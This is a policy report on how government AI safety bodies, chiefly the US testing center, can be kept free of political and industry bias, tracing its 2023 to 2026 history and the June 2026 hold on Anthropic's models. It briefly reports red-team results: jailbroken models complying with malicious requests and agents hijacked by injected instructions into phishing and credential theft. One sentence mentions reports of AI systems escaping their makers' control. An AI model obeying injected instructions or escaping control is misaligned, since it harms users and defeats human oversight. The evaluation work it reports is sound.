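# Keeping Government AI Safety Bodies Impartial: Appointment, Independence and Appeals

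## What AI safety bodies decide and where politics can enter

AI safety bodies are government organizations that test, assess or rule on the risks of advanced AI models. The UK and the US announced the first ones, each called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted five more jurisdictions that had set up similar bodies within a year. The institutes in the UK, the US and Japan had no regulatory powers. Their main work was safety evaluation, in which staff give an AI system a series of tasks to learn what it can do and how it behaves, for instance when a user wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

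The US institute (the Center) is part of the Commerce Department. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. A small number of companies make frontier models, meaning those at or near the most capable level of their time. Nearly every finding therefore helps or hurts a particular company, and a body that favors one company can do real damage.

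### From choosing a test to stopping a release

The decisions open to a safety body differ a great deal in force. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Decision | What the body does | What a biased body could do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Picks the models, the dangers and the thresholds | Examine one company closely and leave its rival alone |
| Running tests | Tries the model on dangerous tasks and records the results | Stop probing early, or score borderline results one way |
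| Publishing results | Settles what outsiders learn, and when | Bury an awkward finding |
| Advising on release | Tells a company or a minister whether the model looks safe enough | Shade the advice toward what the minister wants |
| Certifying | Declares that a model meets a standard it must meet before release | Pass one model and fail another much like it |
| Imposing a hold | Delays or blocks the release or training of a model | Keep a company out of the market |

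US policy in 2026 included both ends of this range. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Companies may then volunteer such a model for up to 30 days of government examination before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer can decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short.

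A government can also make testing compulsory without giving the testing body the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal of this kind, in which developers must submit to an evaluation by the Center but may release the model anyway if the Center misses a deadline. The strength of such a requirement depends on whether the Center has enough staff to meet its deadlines. A government that wanted to let every model through could leave posts unfilled without giving anyone an order.

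Others want certification. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for mandatory vetting to determine whether a model is safe to release. According to Lawfare, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that developers prove their models safe in advance, as drug makers do for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, the company switched off both models for every customer. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The department lifted the restriction on June 30.

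The case for independence grows stronger as a safety body's decisions become more powerful, mainly because companies have weaker remedies against such decisions. A company that thinks a test report is unfair can publish its own results or invite an outside laboratory to repeat the work, but it has no comparable response to a hold. The power to stop a model also gives the government bargaining leverage. When the June restriction ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models as well. No published rule required those terms, and AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) concluded that the Commerce Department had strong-armed the company.

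Protecting only the stronger decisions would be a mistake, though, because a hold depends on test results, and those depend on which tests someone chose to run. If that choice is biased, an honest official can issue a slanted ruling without knowing it. A body can also have more power than its official labels suggest. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's "voluntary" reviews, taken together with its other steps, already amount to licensing in practice.

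### Where political direction can enter

Political direction means an instruction or pressure from elected leaders, or their staff, about how a body should decide. It may be lawful. The most useful account of where it enters comes from older industries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries for *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), most of them in energy, communications, transport and water. *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016), written by members of the same team for The Regulatory Review, calls the points where political direction enters "pinch points" and warns that they get worse in combination, as when an election coincides with a jump in oil prices and a change of agency head.

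Politics can first enter through a safety body's founding document. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, and a later president can revoke it. A statute is a law passed by the legislature, and only another statute can repeal it. President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. British ministers have similar freedom because the UK institute has no legislative basis. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) records that the government renamed it the AI Security Institute within 15 months and narrowed its scope toward national security.

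An OECD survey of regulators suggests that the visible part of the appointment process matters less than one would expect. Parliamentary hearings are fairly open, but the earlier step of drawing up the list of candidates often is not. Only eight of the regulators surveyed used a search committee to find a new chair. US law also distinguishes officers by rank. Principal officers answer directly to the president and need Senate confirmation. Inferior officers work under another officer, and Congress may let a department head appoint them without a Senate vote.

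The power to dismiss an official has a longer-lasting influence than the power to appoint one because it can affect every decision the official makes in office. At-will removal means that a president or minister can dismiss an official without giving a reason. For-cause protection is a law that permits dismissal only on stated grounds, in the US usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Institutional Arrangements* argues that unless politicians show extraordinary self-control, a regulator whom they can remove at will has reason to serve their short-term interests. This incentive exists even if no one threatens the regulator. In the US, for-cause protection is now in doubt for most commissions because the Supreme Court struck it down for the Federal Trade Commission in June 2026, in a decision explained in the Congressional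 Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

Politicians can also apply pressure less visibly, through a body's budget. In the OECD survey, 88% of regulators received their budgets one year at a time, which gives a displeased government or parliament an early chance to cut them. Multi-year funding makes such cuts harder. The Center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

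Politics can also enter through the tests themselves, though this is easy to overlook. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because no outside expert can catch an error. Secrecy makes the problem worse. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

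After the tests, a superior must approve the report before outsiders see it, a step called clearance. The superior can ask for softer wording or simply not act on the draft. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that critics raised this fear about the Center in November 2026, when it had stopped publishing its research and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

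The last points where politics can enter are the final decision and the appeal. A safety body may do careful work and then hand it to a minister who decides on other grounds. A minister may also hear the appeal, and the OECD's indicators of independence include which body, other than a court, can overturn a regulator's decisions. US courts normally review only final agency action, which means a completed decision with legal consequences. An order that blocks a release would ordinarily qualify, but a poor test score or a private hint that a launch would be unwise probably would not, even if the company gives in to it. Under a clause that is standard in such orders, Executive Order 14409 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so an aggrieved company would have to rely on some other law.

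### Policy, facts and the particular case

Only some of this influence is improper. To identify which, it helps to separate three tasks that a single ruling can combine: deciding how much risk the country will accept, finding out what a given model can do, and applying the accepted level of risk to that model and its maker.

Elected leaders have a strong claim to decide how much risk to accept. More safety may mean slower medical research, lost revenue or a weaker position against a rival country, and laboratory results don't show how to make these trade-offs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, calls such weighing a political process, not a technocratic one. The OECD similarly assigns policy to the government and the administration of rules to the regulator.

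But a model's abilities, such as whether it can find a certain class of software flaw, do not change with an election.

The June 2026 hold shows how hard these tasks can be to separate. The government apparently believed that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed the significance of the finding, saying that the technique uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also disputed the policy, denying that a narrow potential jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Outside observers questioned the policy's application, asking why it fell on this company and no other. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that some speculated the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department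 of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had different facts, a lower tolerance for risk, or a grudge against the company.

The tasks can overlap. Setting the score at which a model counts as dangerous means deciding how much risk is acceptable, even if the scale looks technical. The OECD regards such grey areas as inevitable and advises governments and regulators to identify them in advance. The timing of a minister's intervention can help distinguish policy from fact-finding. A minister sets policy by announcing that no company may release a model that gives real assistance with a biological weapon. But if he sees one company's results and then asks the testers to look again at the score, he has moved into fact-finding, and the testers will understand what answer he hopes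 for.

### Independence from politicians and independence from industry

An AI safety body is independent from politicians when they cannot dictate its findings on a particular model or punish the staff for them. It is independent from industry when companies cannot do the same through money, future jobs, or control over information. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public.

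Protecting a regulator from industry pressure can expose it to political pressure, and vice versa. Many regulators make departing heads wait two or three years before they take an industry job. The OECD found that this can deter experienced people from industry and attract career civil servants, who can return to their old ministries afterwards and may be more open to pressure from them. Fees from companies free a regulator from annual budget negotiations, but a badly designed fee can leave it short of money or captured by the companies that pay. The OECD concluded that the source of the money matters less than how a government sets the amount and controls the spending.

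AI safety bodies also depend on companies, because testers need access to models that companies own. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that safety institutes draw their influence from political backing and industry cooperation, and that working closely with leading companies brings a risk of capture and makes institutes less willing to enforce rules. Where access is voluntary, political backing may be the main reason a company cooperates. A testing body that politicians left entirely alone could therefore become more beholden to the companies.

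Companies can also influence AI safety bodies through politicians. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that concerns raised with the White House by Amazon's chief executive prompted the June order against Anthropic. The concerns may have been sound, but if an office follows the White House's lead, anyone the White House listens to can influence it.

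Disclosure rules can handle some conflicts of interest. A tester who owns shares, for example, can declare them and step aside. Political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) acknowledges, and the remedies still need research. A body's legal form is also an imperfect guide to its independence. *The independence of regulatory authorities*, a study of European regulators, found that formal independence did not always go with independence in practice, and the OECD team noted that a unit inside a ministry can be more independent than a separate agency.

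### Biased allies and unaccountable experts

People who distrust the present arrangements mostly fear that a president's allies will bend safety findings to reward friends and hurt opponents. The fear crosses party lines. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) expects that an AI regulator on the FDA model would punish politically disfavored companies, and it considers the risk of retaliation especially high because AI produces speech. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, speaking about the Center, hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who would serve the public. Cato's worry is a reason to withhold the power altogether, while Siegel Singh's is a reason to choose carefully who holds it. The public record so far gives grounds to suspect favoritism in the June hold but does not prove it, and the secrecy made the suspicion worse.

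The opposite fear is that experts will answer to no one. An official with the power to hold back a frontier model could affect a whole economy, and voters would have no way to remove her. Chief Justice John Roberts made the constitutional version of this argument in the Federal Trade Commission case, saying that officials must be removable so that they remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people," as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. Some also support the Center's closer ties to the White House for practical reasons, because they expect those ties to bring it prominence and perhaps more money, which a small testing unit badly needs.

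Few people would want an unelected scientist to decide how much danger the country should live with, or a president's staff to edit a test score. Rulings on particular companies are harder to assign because both concerns apply. They take judgment that no rule can fully supply, so someone should be accountable for them, but they are also where a political favor is worth the most.

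## The US testing center under two presidents, 2023 to 2026

Congress has never written the Center's duties into law. The Center tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers, evaluates foreign models and is nominally responsible for coordinating other agencies on AI risk. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The Center's short history shows that, without asking the legislature, an administration can change such a body's name, mission and head, what it publishes and whom its staff answer to.

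### From safety institute to industry contact, 2023 to 2025

In November 2023, just after President Biden signed his executive order on AI safety, the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute at his direction. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. NIST later signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. The public saw results only when the people in charge chose to publish them.

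The institute survived President Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its emphasis. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. NIST (2025) announced that the Center would serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Lutnick also kept a security role for it. That summer, the administration's AI Action Plan gave it the added task of testing Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. The Center published a critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025.

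These changes look like ordinary political direction, because Lutnick announced them openly, they concerned the Center's purpose and not its findings about any company, and the testing continued. The events of 2026 are harder to classify.

### A director dropped after four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently Anthropic, to lead the Center. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

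The department confirmed the switch on the record, but the motive is less certain. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns lost the job after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in open conflict with the administration, which had designated it a supply chain risk after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. A recent job at a company the Center tests fairly raises questions about conflicts of interest, but the department did not give that as a reason, and it presumably knew where Burns had worked when it picked him. If the Post's account is right, the White House's conflict with one developer helped decide who would run the office that tests that developer's models.

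The Center's work with companies was growing at the time. On May 5, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month, according to Transformer, the department removed the section of its website describing the agreements and did not explain why.

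### The June order and who runs it

When Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, the Center was already running voluntary tests of new models before their release. But he put the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of designing the order's classified test and voluntary framework instead.

The White House text of the order does not mention the Center. It lists the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, only as one of the offices that the three lead agencies must consult. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, compared the signed order with a draft from May and found that this role for Commerce was added late. The draft had also allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, which the signed order reduced to 30. Some industry officials wanted 14. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not assess whether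 a model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

The order came with no new money. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described CISA, one of the three lead agencies, as "in tatters": the administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and the agency had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. Congress established CISA by law in 2018, so its condition suggests that a statute alone may not protect a safety body.

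### The halt to publication

On June 9, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the Center to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report, which relied on unnamed sources and identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials also complained that the order gave the Center's work to a new group. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

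No official has published the instruction, so its wording and the exact reason for it remain unknown. The halt is better established, since the Associated Press stated as fact in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the Center had stopped publishing its research.

The Center still produced some work. In July it and its British counterpart released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In October the data company Scale published a test of chemistry risks made in partnership with the Center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On November 24 the Center asked for public comment on a draft about evaluation methods, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). "Uplift" means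 the extra help a person gets from an AI system, and "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI.

The Center could therefore still publish on methods and on at least one foreign model, but it no longer reported regularly on how safely particular models performed. Officials might hold such reports back because they contain details that would help an attacker, or because they would embarrass an American company. The public evidence doesn't show which reason applies.

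### A bystander to the June hold

Three days after the Journal's story, the Commerce Department issued the order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline. The Center is part of that department and seems to have tested the model only days before. Yet Transformer found that the Center was "only peripherally involved" in the decision, which resulted from a struggle for influence among cabinet members, White House aides and business leaders. Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and government officials afterwards.

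Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) gives a similar picture. Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has no direct responsibility for AI testing, was the contact when Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic's safety. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Much of this comes from people speaking anonymously about their rivals, so the details may be unreliable, but neither account reports that the Center's test results affected the outcome.

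Outsiders cannot check what those results were. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), Anthropic claimed that the Center's researchers had tested both its earlier and its new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This may well be accurate, but the Center was publishing no report that could confirm or correct it, so the company was free to characterize the government's opinion of its own product.

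### A resignation and questions from Congress

Fall resigned on July 20, after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure and, as Quartz (2026) reported, gave no reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). In its April statement, the department had called Fall the "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become NIST's director on June 30, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

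Members of Congress from both parties asked questions about the Center that summer. On June 26, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Budd (2026) supported a larger role for the NSA and accepted that some findings might have to stay secret, but asked them to let the Center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help American researchers and companies, and that the Center had warned businesses away from unsafe products through its reports on Chinese models.

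In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated August 3, five Democrats asked which agencies and officials evaluate a model's risks, which decide on restrictions, and what role the Center plays. They also asked whether independent experts could help design the tests. The senators acknowledged that real security concerns might have prompted the June actions, but two months after the order, they evidently could not tell from public documents who was in charge.

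Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on August 13. Khanna (2026) gave him until September 1 to provide the specific justification for removing the Center's leaders, taking down the web page on testing agreements and blocking the reports. He wrote that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. Press reports match his account of Burns, but the Commerce Department and the July 20 news coverage describe Fall's departure as a resignation.

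### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration then added new structures around the Center but left its position unsettled. On September 29, Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Center's latest name uses the new term.

At a White House meeting with AI executives that week, Trump also announced a voluntary safety accord. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that its parties include six frontier developers and that the government may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" after alarming reports of AI systems that escaped their makers' control. By early November, his administration had not explained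 how it would monitor the companies' compliance. The Center would be an obvious candidate to do this monitoring.

On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that coordinates federal work on AI. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Trump could dissolve it as easily as he created it. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority, so it has to work through powers that its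 members or other agencies already hold.

### Staff who answer to the White House

Eight days later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior Center officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the Center's leadership closer to where decisions on AI were made. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the Center six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's dismissal.

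The Associated Press story of November 8 cites two other sources, both former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. They described a looser arrangement, in which Center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office that the story does not name. The two accounts may describe the same change at different stages. Both come from unnamed people, and the administration has published no order setting out the new reporting line. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the Center.

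If the testing staff stay at the Commerce Department on paper but take instructions from elsewhere, Lutnick and Raman can be asked to answer for decisions they did not make. A president could avoid this problem by moving the office into the White House through a published order, because Congress and the companies would then know who was responsible for its work. The lack of a permanent director adds to the confusion. On November 8, Raman was still doubling as acting director, more than three months after the department had expected to name a successor to Fall.

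### A small budget

The Center's regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the Center's because it counts about $15 million for the Center in 2026. The extra $5 million is half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The two comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

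The Center has talented people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But the difference in resources may already show in the results. When developers release a new model, they usually publish a document describing its risks and how they tested for them. The documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the Center.

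A small office is also easier to redirect. If three senior officials left, the Center could lose much of its experienced leadership, while the NSA would hardly be affected. A bill before the House would write the Center's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million, and a broader draft would authorize $100 million. Neither had become law by early December.

### What closeness to the president has brought

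The June hold lends some support to those who hope that closer ties to the White House will bring the Center prominence and money, since the Center's tests apparently had little influence on senior officials' decision. The British institute is a more encouraging example of closeness to political leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government than the Center has.

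But the timing weakens their case. If The Information is right, two White House officials have helped manage the Center since about April. During that time it lost two directors, largely stopped publishing and had little say in the government's most forceful action against an AI company. The White House also cannot increase the Center's regular budget by itself, because Congress has to appropriate the money.

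Critics fear that officials will alter or withhold the Center's findings to please the technology industry. The halt to publication already withholds them, whatever its purpose. It is less clear that industry wanted the halt, since OpenAI publicly called for a stronger Center in the week before the Journal's report. Genuine concern about dangerous information, rivalry between agencies and a wish to control the news could each explain the halt just as well as deference to companies.

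No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. The closest case is an omission Khanna raised in August. The Center's latest evaluations of Chinese models reportedly left out results on censorship and propaganda, even though the administration's own Action Plan called for the Center to study both. The Center may have stopped running those tests, or it may have run them and withheld the results. Only withholding the results would amount to suppressing a finding, and it is unclear from Khanna's letter which happened.

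The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring while most of the Center's reports stay unpublished, because outsiders cannot compare what they are told with an earlier or fuller version. The Kimi K3 assessment is better protected because British testers shared in the work. An American official who wanted to soften its conclusions would have needed their cooperation or risked their objecting in public.

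## Telling a biased decision from a policy choice

Outsiders rarely see a safety body's original test results, so they have to look for bias in the decision and the circumstances around it. Political bias means treating like cases differently because of a company's or person's politics, or changing a factual finding to suit political leaders. A policy choice can do one company great harm without meeting that definition. For example, if a government holds back every model that can write working malware, and only one company has built such a model, the policy affects only that company.

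Five tests help to tell the two apart.

| Test | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Like cases get like treatment | The body holds one company's model and clears a rival's with the same scores | The models differ in a way the scores miss, such as how many people use them |
| Officials fix the criteria before testing | The threshold moves after the results come in | Testers found a fault in the original test |
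| The stated reasons match the evidence | Officials switch to a new reason when someone disproves the first | They acted quickly and understood the danger better later |
| The timing is unrelated to political disputes | The decision comes days after the company criticizes a minister | The dispute brought a real problem to light |
| Outsiders can reproduce the result | Nobody outside the body can rerun the test | The details would help an attacker |

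Failing one of the five tests is only weak evidence of bias. Failing several is stronger evidence, especially when the failures show up in unrelated evidence such as dates and test scores. A biased decision can still pass all five, because a politician could write a general-sounding rule that only one company breaks, announce it in advance and apply it faithfully. Catching this requires asking whether officials would have written the same rule if it had hurt an ally.

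### The DeepSeek evaluation

In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, the Center compared three of the Chinese developer's models with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Some were public, and the Center built others privately with universities and federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

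The gap was wider on security. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The Center also gave agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow these instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

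Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report a "political hit piece disguised as science" that protected corporate power from open research. He objected that there was no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. That is a weak reply to the main security findings, which were about how easily a third party could misuse or hijack the models.

The Center's caveats are part of its defense. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, it called its results preliminary, said its measurements had known limitations, and denied that including a model in the report asserted "superiority over any other model". Lutnick was less careful in the press release, where he announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted.

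The evaluation is fairly reproducible, although outsiders cannot rerun the private benchmarks. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, run the public benchmarks and try a common jailbreak, so the Center would have risked embarrassment by inventing a gap of 94% to 8%. The choice of subject was a policy decision that the administration had announced in its AI Action Plan.

Any slant is in the framing. The release lists cost among the areas where DeepSeek trails American models, but the supporting figure compares DeepSeek's best model with a single American model, which cost 35% less on average for similar performance. A test built around the Chinese Communist Party's talking points can detect only that party's influence, so it can't show whether American models favor American official narratives.

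The Center's later work makes a general bias against Chinese models less likely. In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, NIST reported that the model scored 96% on one mathematics benchmark, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a point ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. V4 scored 74% to GPT-5.5's 81% on a public software benchmark, but 44% to 78% on one that the Center had built and kept private. Two American models also scored much lower on the private benchmark, with Opus 4.6 falling from 79% to 60% and GPT-5.4 mini from 73% to 41%. This makes it more likely that the private benchmark is harder, or that developers had trained their models on material from the public one, than that the Center rigged its test.

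Suspicion will persist anyway, because the Center must also promote U.S. industry. According to NIST, its mission includes working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards for the technology. This gives the Center a motive to judge U.S. products to be better, even if its staff resist it.

### Arguments over ideology

Conservatives had their own complaint about the institute that President Biden created. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal his executive order on AI, which they accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and Lutnick later echoed this complaint in remarks about censorship. The complaint has some basis in the institute's research agenda. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's outside research partners. Under the old version, partners were asked to help find and correct discriminatory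 behavior in models, such as by race or gender. In the new version, NIST dropped AI safety and fairness and added "reducing ideological bias".

Supporters of the old agenda regard discrimination as a defect that testers can measure, like a security flaw. They argue that a model that ranks job applicants by race is a bad product no matter who is president. Critics answer that deciding which differences in treatment are unfair is a political judgment, and that a safety institute should not make it.

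The complaint has much less basis in what the institute reported about particular models. In late 2024 it published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, run jointly with the British institute. The tests covered biology, cyber capabilities and software development, and did not grade either model's political opinions. No public evidence shows that the institute treated a company better or worse because of the company's politics. The institute's agenda was a policy choice, and the next administration was entitled to change it.

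The new administration then applied its own view of ideology to federal purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The administration argued that taxpayers should not pay for distorted answers, citing an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and the Founding Fathers. The order covers only what the government buys, and vendors can comply partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation replied that the government was using its purchasing power to push private companies toward its own politics.

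As written, the neutrality rule applies to every political view, but the order names only "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a dogma to avoid. It therefore matters whether agencies would also reject a model that leaned the other way. Public Citizen and allied groups raised this issue in August 2025, when they asked the White House budget office to bar xAI's Grok for failing the order's own standard. Grok had posted antisemitic remarks that July. In September the government signed an agreement to offer Grok to agencies.

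This looks like uneven treatment, although xAI had apologized and said it had fixed the problem. The budget office did not issue guidance on applying the order until December. Agencies therefore had no settled criteria when they made the choice, and when criteria are vague, people can easily suspect bias but will find it hard to prove.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon provides the fullest evidence, because a lawsuit revealed internal memos and emails. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created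 with saboteurs and spies in mind, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its technology.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He made the designation formal on March 3.

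It rested on two statutes, which sent Anthropic to two courts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Her findings match the warning signs closely:

- **Like cases.** The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. What set Anthropic apart, in its view, was a lack of trust.
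- **Criteria and sequence.** Hegseth announced the result on a Friday. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the four-page risk analysis the following Monday. Pentagon rules assign that analysis to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic.
- **Reasons and evidence.** Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government fell back on the danger of hidden changes in future versions.
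- **Timing.** The punishment came one day after Amodei's statement. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown.

On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin thought the email was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

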